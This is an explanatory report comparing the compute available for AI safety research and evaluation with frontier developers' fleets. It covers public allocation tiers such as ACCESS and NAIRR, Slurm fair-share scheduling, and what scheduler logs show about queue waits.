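# Compute for AI safety research and evaluation compared with compute for frontier development

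## Who uses AI compute, and what it is used for

Compute means the use of computer chips to build, study and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on text, images or practice problems. Inference uses the finished numbers to answer requests. Both need specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), though Google and Amazon design their own chips.

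Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, own or rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which they need to make stronger models and serve customers. Safety research (work meant to make models less likely to cause harm) and evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do) require the same chips, as do university and government scientists who study models from outside these companies. How much compute safety work gets therefore depends on who has the chips and what else they could use them for.

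### Units

The simplest unit of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor (GPU) reserved or used for one hour. Reserving eight GPUs for a day takes up 192 GPU-hours, even if the program crashes partway through.

A GPU-hour provides different amounts of computation on different chips, so analysts convert fleets into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data set from a research institute that tracks the AI industry, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is weaker than the H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips on an Indiana campus that Amazon built for the developer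 Anthropic as about 470,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specification sheets and leaves out memory and network speed. Epoch AI also does not estimate how much of the time the chips sit idle.

Money is the third unit, and often the only one that companies publish. At $2 an hour, 20,000 H100s cost about $350 million a year, but prices vary widely. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind pays under $1 per H100-equivalent hour on Google's own chips. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour if the GPUs are recent Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes. Comparisons between companies also depend on the measure. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's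 at the end of that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year may each explain part of the gap.

### One chip, one job

A chip performs a limited number of operations per second. Two programs can share a chip by splitting it or taking turns, but each then gets only part of its capacity, and unused chip time can't be saved for later. Compute used for one purpose is therefore unavailable for others.

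SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), said in its share-offering filing that it was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the first Colossus site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI estimates the two sites' capacity at around 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with around 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after the deal.

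The trade-off is harder to see within a single company. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded that capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Compute is scarce across the industry. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), even the nearly $700 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies that year would not buy enough compute to meet demand. During such a shortage, chips used for safety experiments could otherwise have earned money or trained a model.

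### What a developer does with its chips

The most visible use of AI compute is serving customers. When a paying programmer asks Claude, Anthropic's model, a question, chips in a data centre compute the answer. Companies also use compute for capability research, which means experiments aimed at making models stronger. For example, a company might train a dozen small models on different mixtures of data to learn which mixture to use in a large run. The final training run, such as the Grok 5 run at Colossus II, produces the model that the company releases.

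Safety research uses chips in much the same way as capability research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. An experiment may record these numbers as the model processes millions of passages, then train a second network to sort them into recognisable concepts. For an evaluation, testers might have an unreleased model try several hundred times to break into a simulated company network. Monitoring means checking the inputs, outputs or actions of models in use. For example, a smaller model might read a chatbot's conversations as they happen and cut off an answer about making nerve agents.

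Some runs belong under two of these headings. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT by asking people to rank a model's answers and then rewarding the model for the kind of answer they preferred. The method grew partly out of alignment research, the branch of safety research that tries to make models do what people intend, and InstructGPT was more truthful and somewhat less toxic than GPT-3. It was also a better product. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An accountant could count that run as safety, capability, or partly each, and the choice would change the company's safety share, so anyone auditing that share needs a rule for mixed work.

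Published accounts divide compute into much broader categories. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, and gave R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* draws on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access accounted for at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Safety research and evaluation presumably fall within that remainder, but the figures don't list them or monitoring separately.

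The distinction between research and inference is becoming less clear, because researchers now run finished models to do research. According to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

### How much the main developers have

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover five developers. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for all AI chips operating worldwide at the time.

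| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The world total is also uncertain, because chips spend time in transit, in storage and in half-built data centres before they are used. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were operating, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and operation; a lag of two quarters gives 12 million. OpenAI's share is therefore between 10% and 15%. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 38% of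 the larger total and about half of the smaller one, though a longer lag would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on chips their parent companies bought. Epoch AI thinks the five together probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, or serves smaller developers and other customers of the cloud companies.

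The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence. The company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025), and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how each parent company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses, and Epoch AI says this division involves significant guesswork. Epoch AI's documentation also lists 635,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI, while the table uses the figure of 615,000 from the launch announcement.

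Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company's own accounts support the third-quarter figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent in the first half leaves nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. In April, Kim (2026), in *The great compute crunch*, relayed an expectation that the two companies would spend nearly $65 billion combined that year. OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's spending in the first nine months together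 already exceed that amount.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the two companies held a fifth of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and doubts that growth on this scale can continue without a much larger economy to pay for it. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. After that increase, a university with a fixed budget can buy almost a quarter fewer hours.

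### Final runs are a small part of research and development

Public discussion of what AI costs tends to fix on the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of such runs with everything else that three companies spent on research and development compute. For OpenAI in 2024 they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, they took total spending from the share-offering documents and worked out the cost of the final runs as follows:

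cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu put it at 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. At 25% utilisation, a hypothetical training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

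Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in research and development compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is poorly known. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. They also caution that they measured spending in dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation actually performed. Three companies are a small sample, but the final runs' share would have to be several times higher to make up most of the spending.

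Comparing safety compute only with the compute used for final training runs can make safety's share look too large. A safety team with a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 would have had about 1% of the company's research and development compute.

### A public supercomputer on the same scale

Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer for AI research at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each contains a GPU of the H100's generation with the same peak rate for 8-bit operations, so the machine counts as about 5,400 H100-equivalents. That is 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and about a third of the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train one model, Llama 3 405B, released in 2024. If it ran continuously for a year, Isambard-AI would supply all its users combined with about 48 million GPU-hours, worth about $95 million at $2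 each.

The conversion is rough because the size of OpenAI's fleet is uncertain and H100-equivalents do not account for the GH200's larger memory. Depending on the fleet estimate, Isambard-AI's capacity is between 0.25% and 0.44% of OpenAI's. OpenAI also uses a large part of its fleet to serve customers, which Isambard-AI does not have to do. Isambard-AI's capacity is 0.6% of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI devoted to research and development. On either comparison, OpenAI has more than a hundred times as much compute.

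### Amount, share and speed

People who argue about whether safety research gets enough compute often mean different quantities. One is the absolute amount, which determines what experiments are possible. Another is the safety share, meaning safety compute divided by a stated total, which indicates how a company ranks safety against its other aims. The two can move in opposite directions. If OpenAI had given safety 2% of its fleet at the end of 2024 and 1% a year later, the share would have halved, but the amount would have risen from about 7,700 H100-equivalents to about 17,400 because the fleet grew so much. A team with 1% of the company's research and development compute would have had 9,000, more than the whole of Isambard-AI. These percentages are hypothetical, since few developers have disclosed any such share.

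How quickly researchers can get compute matters separately from how much they are allocated, because research proceeds by trial and correction. If each two-hour job waits a day to start, ten successive attempts take about 11 days, however many GPU-hours remain in the account. A scientist with a smaller allocation but no wait could finish in a few days. At public facilities, application tiers and queues cause the delay. Inside a company, a manager may cause it by giving the chips to a product launch that week.

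No single kind of evidence covers all of this. The rules of public programmes set out what applicants may request, and scheduler logs, which are a cluster's records of its jobs, show how long its users waited. Surveys record what researchers think held them back. Publication records can show whether groups with more compute publish more, but those groups also tend to have more of other resources. Measurements of what an evaluation costs show how much is needed, but not how much anyone receives. Public budgets and company disclosures come closest to giving amounts and shares, though the publisher chooses the definitions. Where companies disclose nothing, there are only leaks and proxies such as headcounts. Audit designs describe how an outsider could check a company's figure, and formal models calculate how large the safety share should be under certain assumptions, but neither can supply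 the actual figure.

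## How public facilities ration compute by tier and queue

To use a public supercomputer, a researcher normally has to apply for an allocation, which is the amount of compute a project may use over a set period. The researcher then submits jobs, which are programs for the machine to run, and each job waits in a queue until software called a scheduler starts it.

Most programmes divide their allocations into tiers, so that a small request needs only a short form and a quick check, while a large one goes to a panel of scientists.

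### Applying for an allocation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on supercomputers at universities and research centres. ACCESS takes projects from any field if a US-based researcher or educator leads them. Graduate students can lead projects only in the two smallest tiers, and companies must be prepared to publish their results. Since 2025 ACCESS has excluded people without an institution, even as collaborators on someone else's project, so self-employed researchers, including any who work on AI safety, can't take part.

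ACCESS's three smaller tiers are Explore, Discover and Accelerate. They provide credits, which researchers exchange for time on a machine of their choice. An Explore application needs only an abstract, a Discover application one page and an Accelerate application three to five pages. ACCESS's *Use credits* gives the limits as 400,000 credits for Explore, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. ACCESS typically decides within two weeks. It releases half of the credits up front and the rest after a progress report.

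Larger projects need a Maximize award. According to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, applicants write up to ten pages on their research and the runs it needs, and up to five more on how well their code performs. Reviewers can reject a proposal that lacks the performance measurements. The review panel meets twice a year. The last application window closed on 31 July 2026, for awards starting on 1 October. The next opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027, for awards starting on 1 April. A team that missed the July deadline therefore has to wait eight months from that date to start, instead of two.

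The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads with other agencies and private partners, supports only projects with an AI component. It began as a pilot in 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules as of January 2026. A Start-Up project gives a team one machine for up to three months, and reviewers assess the short application within two weeks. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) caps how much these projects can request. A Research project lasts up to 12 months and needs a proposal of no more than three pages. At least two reviewers read the proposal, and then a committee with members from every participating facility matches successful projects to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months, and successful teams get access to their machine one to three weeks later.

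The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), a supercomputing centre at a national laboratory, gave a shorter timetable for the pilot's May 2024 call. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, applicants who submitted by the 15th of a month would have a decision by the end of that month. Reviews may have slowed since then, or the earlier timetable may not have included the time needed to match projects to machines.

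In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, which had by then supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The money is for a national portal, user support and coordination between facilities, and the chips have to come from other sources.

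Canada allocates compute through a yearly competition. VIU Library's *Digital Research Alliance of Canada 2026 Resource Allocation Competition* lists 4 November 2025 as the deadline for 2026 allocations, including fast-track applications. Groups without an award can still submit jobs but can expect longer waits. Small and large AI projects have separate routes at the UK AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, and at the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs supercomputers for the European Union and its partner countries.

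| Programme and tier | Size limit | Who can lead a project | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | US-based researchers and educators, including graduate students | Usually within 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Discover | 1,500,000 credits | The same | Usually within 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | The same, except graduate students | Usually within 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | None overall, though a facility may set its own | The same, except graduate students | Twice a year |
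| NAIRR Start-Up | Capped; one machine for up to 3 months | US-based researchers with an AI project | Within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR Research | No defined limit in 2024; up to 12 months | US-based researchers with an AI project | Notice within 3 months, then 1–3 weeks of set-up |
| Canada's competition | For requests above a set minimum | Research groups, and teams running shared platforms | Once a year |

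### What an allocation buys

According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, a credit is worth about one hour on one processor core, and a GPU-hour uses more credits because it provides more computing. The rate differs between machines. The University of Illinois runs DeltaAI, a supercomputer built for AI work. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* directs requests for less than 11,250 H100 hours to the Explore and Discover tiers. If that figure corresponds to Discover's full limit, an H100 hour uses about 133 credits, so Explore's limit covers about 3,000 hours and Accelerate's about 22,500.

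Three thousand GPU-hours can run an eight-GPU server for 16 days, which is enough for many small experiments. Accelerate's 22,500 GPU-hours equal less than an hour and a half on the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. The Accelerate limit applies to the whole life of a research grant, so a team can't get another 3 million credits each year on the same grant.

The Maximize tier is larger, but still small compared with a frontier developer's compute. In the round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects, according to its *Announcements* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents to research and development at the end of 2025, enough to provide 4 million GPU-hours in about four and a half hours. The real gap is wider, because many of the GPUs ACCESS allocates are older than the H100.

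*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, estimates the capacity of the pilot's government machines at roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. That is about the size of Isambard-AI, but NAIRR's some 29,000 GPUs and 27,500 CPUs are spread over many machines, and researchers can't combine them for one large training run. The machines that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 GPUs of the H100's generation at five centres. The largest group, 608 GPUs, is at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Some of these machines also serve ACCESS projects. Companies contribute more computing to NAIRR, but they can stop. In January 2026, the cloud services contributed by Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause.

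### When requests exceed supply

The Maximize panel judges each proposal without considering how much time is available. If the recommended awards far exceed what the machines can provide, ACCESS applies a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. In the September 2024 round, the average project received 90% of its request, and ACCESS could have awarded more. That average excludes people who didn't apply because they needed an answer sooner, and it doesn't show whether applicants asked for less than they needed to improve their chances.

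In the smaller tiers, a shortage affects researchers after they have won their credits. A facility can refuse to exchange credits for time on a machine that is too busy, and since March 2025 it has been able to charge more credits for that time. A researcher with a valid award may therefore still have to move to a less popular machine. NAIRR's matching committee can likewise reduce an award or offer another machine. In 2024, NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, so applicants could not use a limit to estimate how much they were likely to get.

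*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports more than 600 NAIRR requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. These figures do not give an acceptance rate, because some requests may still have been under review. Canada's 2025 competition awarded 84% of the CPU time that groups requested (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). The proportion may have been quite different for GPUs, which are what AI researchers mainly compete for.

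Facilities can also ration by fixing the total allocation in advance. For its autumn round, CISL's *September 18th Deadline* (2026) offered university researchers up to 500,000 GPU-hours on Derecho, a machine at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. That is about a third of the roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours that Derecho's 328 A100 GPUs could supply in the six months between rounds.

### How a scheduler orders jobs

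Many supercomputers use Slurm, an open-source scheduler. A user submits a job with a request for a number of GPUs, a maximum running time and the account to charge. Slurm checks the request against the account's limits before starting the job. On DeltaAI, each node, or server, has four GPUs, and NCSA's *Job Accounting* explains that a job with exclusive use of a node for an hour is charged four GPU-hours. The charge is the same if the program uses only one GPU.

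Slurm then calculates a priority for each waiting job. Leaving out some minor terms, the sum is:

priority = (age weight × age) + (fair-share weight × fair-share) + (size weight × size) + (class weight × class)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the facility chooses the weights. The age factor rises steadily while a job waits, up to a limit that is seven days by default. The fair-share factor lowers the priority of groups that have recently used more than their assigned share. The facility can set the size factor to favour large or small jobs. The last factor reflects the job's quality-of-service class, a label such as "urgent" or "standard" that can carry its own limits as well as extra priority.

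The classic formula for fair-share is:

fair-share = 2^(−U/S)

U is the group's share of recent use on the machine, and S is its assigned share. A group that has used nothing gets a fair-share factor of 1, and one that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. Slurm gives older use less weight, typically halving that weight at a fixed interval, so heavy users regain priority if they stop for a while.

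Suppose groups A and B each have an assigned share of 0.10. Group A has used 0.20 of the machine recently and group B 0.05. Their factors are:

A: 2^(−0.20/0.10) = 2^(−2) = 0.25

B: 2^(−0.05/0.10) = 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71

With a fair-share weight of 10,000, group B's jobs start about 4,600 points ahead of group A's. If the age weight is also 10,000 and age stops counting after seven days, a waiting job gains about 1,430 points a day. After waiting about 3.2 days, a job from group A ranks above a new, otherwise identical job from group B. If the age weight is only 3,000, waiting can add at most 3,000 points, so group A's job never closes the gap through age alone. In this example, age can overcome the difference only if its weight is more than 46% of the fair-share weight.

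Group A may lose its lead even with the higher age weight, because its job stops gaining points after seven days, while a later job from group B keeps gaining them until it is also a week old. Running less for a while is more likely to help group A. If it runs nothing until the weight of its past use has halved, and the machine is otherwise as busy as before, U falls to 0.10 and group A's factor doubles to 0.5.

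Many sites now use a different algorithm, Fair Tree, which has been Slurm's default since 2019. It divides each group's assigned share by its recent use and ranks the groups by the result, which is 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B. It then ranks the users within each group the same way. Because group B ranks higher, all its users come ahead of group A's. A user's factor depends on their position in the full ranking, so the figures of 0.25 and 0.71 no longer apply, and the gap between two users' factors depends on how many others rank between them.

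### Backfill, pre-emption and booking

Jobs do not always start in order of priority. Suppose the top job needs eight nodes, six are idle, and two more will become free in five hours. The scheduler reserves the six idle nodes for that job, which will start when the other two are free. Through a process called backfill, it can first use the six nodes for a four-hour job from further down the queue, because that job will finish in time. A six-hour job on the same nodes would delay the top job, so it has to wait.

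Researchers benefit from backfill if they can divide their work into short jobs. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada advises groups without an award to keep jobs in the queue regularly and to submit short ones that need few cores, since these generally start much sooner. Many such groups get at least as much compute this way as the minimum competitive award provides. AI training can also be split into short jobs if the program saves its progress often and resumes in the next job, but a model that needs hundreds of GPUs at once will rarely fit into a gap in the schedule.

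Some facilities also let users who have used up their allocation run jobs on spare computing time. At a computing centre of Argonne National Laboratory, users who had used up their quarterly allocation could submit jobs to a backfill queue, with a 12-hour limit per job on two of the clusters (LCRC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Q2 Allocations*).

Pre-emption lets a scheduler stop a running job to make room for a more important one. Stanford University built it into the tiers of its Marlowe cluster. From January to August 2026, basic users paid $0.20 per GPU-hour for jobs that the cluster could interrupt, while medium and large projects paid $0.25 for jobs that it could not, according to Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge*. The discount is worthwhile for a program that saves its work every few minutes, but if nothing has been saved, one interruption after ten hours costs more than the discount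 saves over 30 hours.

A facility can also reserve nodes for a maintenance period, a class or a particular project. Researchers who must book GPU time in advance know when a job will start, but corrections take longer. If a facility requires five days' notice, a researcher who finds a bug in the first hour has to wait another five days. Ten successive attempts would take at least 50 days, compared with about 11 when each job waits a day. Booking several slots at once would shorten that, though some would probably be wasted.

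Such delays can be hard to avoid when data is restricted, because researchers can't take the work to another machine. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. In its second stage, 12 teams trained models on confidential population registers using the Dutch national supercomputer. Each team could submit only once, compared with up to five times in the earlier survey stage. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.59 of a simpler decision-tree method. Sivak and colleagues think the results are probably the best possible with the data, time and computing available. More attempts might have helped the larger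 models, but the contest could not test that.

### The case for tiers, and the cost in speed

Tiers and fair-share scheduling keep a laboratory with thousands of jobs ready to run from filling a public machine for weeks, and they give a newcomer with a one-page proposal some chance of using the same hardware. Allocations also make researchers account for what they use. ACCESS requires progress reports and cancels unused time at the end of an award. The US Department of Energy's Leadership Computing Challenge distributes 10% to 30% of the time on the department's large machines and reclaims some unused time before awards end. It will take back a percentage of each project's unused hours on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027 and give them to others, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

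Older data suggest that this kind of system can put most of the awarded time to use. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) covers the NSF machines that ACCESS's predecessor managed. Researchers used 89% of the time awarded between mid-2011 and the end of 2016. More than a third of the 13,226 awards went entirely unused, but many of these were tiny. The smallest quarter of awards made up only 0.6% of the total time, while the largest 1% made up 36%, and their holders used 97% of it. These figures support light review for small requests and close review for large ones, since an unused small award wastes little time. Review may not have caused the high use, however, because experienced groups with work ready to run are also the most likely to win large awards.

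A machine with little idle time has little room for jobs that arrive unexpectedly. Simakov and colleagues calculated that 10% to 20% more nodes would have let 95% of the backlogged jobs start immediately if allocations had stayed the same. Most of that work ran on ordinary processors, before the current demand for AI chips, so the estimate may not apply to GPU queues today. Still, it suggests that a facility can shorten waits considerably by keeping a modest amount of capacity spare. Public funders may find it hard to defend leaving expensive chips idle.

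The application process is a greater obstacle for fast-moving research. Maximize applicants must justify the number, size and length of their runs, and ACCESS says that inadequate justification is the main reason it reduces or refuses awards. A physicist planning a year of simulations can often provide these figures, but an AI researcher may learn from the first week's results that the rest of the plan is wrong. The most common fields among the 91 Maximize proposals in the September 2024 round were biophysics, materials engineering, condensed matter physics, particle physics and astronomy. The rules suit the way these fields work, but the fields have long been heavy users of supercomputers, so their presence does not show that the rules kept AI researchers away.

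One of the lessons Antypas listed from NAIRR's first year was that access "may need to be faster and more interactive". The Start-Up projects partly address this by letting a team test its code on a machine for a few months and collect the measurements that a larger proposal needs. ACCESS's credits also help, because researchers can choose a machine after the award and apply for a larger tier when they know more.

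The delay therefore mostly affects projects that are both large and urgent. For example, a university team might want 30,000 H100 hours to study a model released in August 2026. At DeltaAI's apparent rate, that is more than Accelerate allows. The team could get about 11,250 hours through Accelerate within two weeks, if the facility accepts the exchange, and the same amount again after a progress report. It would need a Maximize award for the remaining 7,500 hours, which could not start before April 2027.

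## What scheduler logs show about waiting

Scheduler logs record when each job arrived, when it started and how it ended, so anyone with access to them can measure queue times.

### A university cluster in autumn 2024

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, October 2026) analysed ten days of records from autumn 2024 from a shared GPU cluster at Princeton University. The cluster had 89 nodes with 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. Chemists and chemical and biological engineers reserved about 61% of the GPU time, and computer scientists about 5%.

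The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and about two days for multi-GPU jobs. Some single-GPU jobs waited several days. The two-day figure comes from only 343 jobs, seven of which used more than one node. The logs cover ten days, which may not represent a whole year.

GPU compute utilisation averaged 29% over the same ten days, and GPU memory utilisation averaged 16%. Half of the jobs averaged below 5% compute utilisation. Sheinberg and colleagues measured compute utilisation ten times a second, as the share of active streaming multiprocessors, the units in a GPU that do the calculations. This measure is stricter than the one in Nvidia's usual monitoring tool, which can report 100% utilisation when a program uses just one of an A100's 108 units.

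Users also had trouble predicting how long their jobs would run. Only about a fifth of the requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual running time, and 34% of jobs hit their time limit. Some of these timeouts were harmless because the program had saved its progress or the user had left an interactive session open, but others wasted the whole run.

### Why chips sit idle while jobs wait

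A scheduler usually gives a job exclusive use of its GPUs, even if the program needs only a small part of them. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) monitored 756 GPUs on an academic AI cluster in February and March 2026. In jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. For 24% of the time, no program was loaded on them, for instance because the job was still downloading a model. For the remaining 15%, a program was loaded but almost inactive, often after a data transfer. Nobody else could use the GPUs during either kind of pause.

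Some facilities assign more GPUs than the user requests. On Perlmutter, a US national supercomputer, a job that needs one GPU receives all four on its node, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025).

Jobs may also wait because the free GPUs are spread across servers. If eight servers each have one free GPU, a job that needs eight GPUs on one server still can't start. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) found in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* that this fragmentation caused about 80% of the waiting time for multi-GPU jobs on a Microsoft cluster in late 2017. When two-thirds of the GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty.

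Reserving nodes for a large job also leaves GPUs idle. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulated this with job records from a company cluster. The scheduler had four hours' notice of a training job that needed more than 1,200 nodes. As the scheduler cleared nodes for the job, the share of nodes running jobs fell from 90% to below 50%.

Backfill works well only if users estimate running times accurately, because the scheduler treats a two-hour job as a 24-hour one if its owner asked for 24 hours. Running times are hard to estimate in AI research because researchers often decide during a run whether to continue. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the GPU time on a Japanese cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. The paper notes that the right number of training steps is difficult to determine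 in advance.

### From waiting time to experiments

Suppose a researcher repeats an eight-hour experiment and uses each result to design the next run. The number of rounds is:

rounds = length of the period ÷ (wait + running time)

Thirty days contain 720 hours, which gives:

| Wait before each run | Time per round | Rounds in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 90 |
| 2 hours | 10 hours | 72 |
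| 48 hours | 56 hours | About 13 |

The calculation assumes that every wait is the same, no run fails, and the researcher submits the next job as soon as the last one ends, even at night. This last assumption exaggerates how much a short queue slows research. Someone who submits one job each morning completes 30 rounds with or without a two-hour wait, because the result still arrives before the next morning, but completes only ten with a 48-hour wait. A program that chose and submitted the next run automatically would come closer to the figures in the table.

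Median waits probably understate the time lost to queueing, because the total depends on the average wait, and a few very long waits can raise the average well above the median. Waiting also takes up a larger share of each round for short tests than for long ones. With a two-hour wait, a half-hour test spends 80% of each round in the queue, compared with 20% for an eight-hour experiment.

Researchers can recover much of the lost output by submitting jobs in parallel. If seven jobs wait 48 hours and start together each time, the month yields 90 runs, as many as running jobs one at a time with no queue. The researcher still has only about 13 chances to use results to decide what to run next, and must choose all seven variations before seeing results from any of them. Parallel runs therefore help more with comparing seven training settings than with finding a bug.

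Jobs submitted together may not start together. Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, studied logs from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, for one week in October 2025 and another in March 2026. Users often submitted dozens or hundreds of identical jobs within minutes. More than 40% of all jobs were in batches where later jobs tended to wait longer, with a correlation above 0.8 between a job's wait and its place in the batch. Fair-share does not seem to explain this. Past use takes 14 days to lose half its weight on Jean Zay, but the extra waiting disappeared between batches. Garénaux and Bodin suspect that a separate limit on bulk submissions is the cause.

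If the scheduler ran the seven jobs in the example one at a time, each batch would take 104 hours. That would allow about 48 runs in the month instead of 90, and only about seven chances to change course.

### Waiting on other academic machines

On average, jobs occupied more than 90% of the 1,456 GPUs in Jean Zay's H100 section, but many jobs started almost at once. After Garénaux and Bodin removed the large batches from the October data, 1,053 of the 2,844 H100 jobs they analysed had waited less than 45 seconds. A few heavy users did most of the waiting. On every section of the machine, 80% of users together accounted for less than 10% of it, so the average wait is a poor measure of a typical user's experience.

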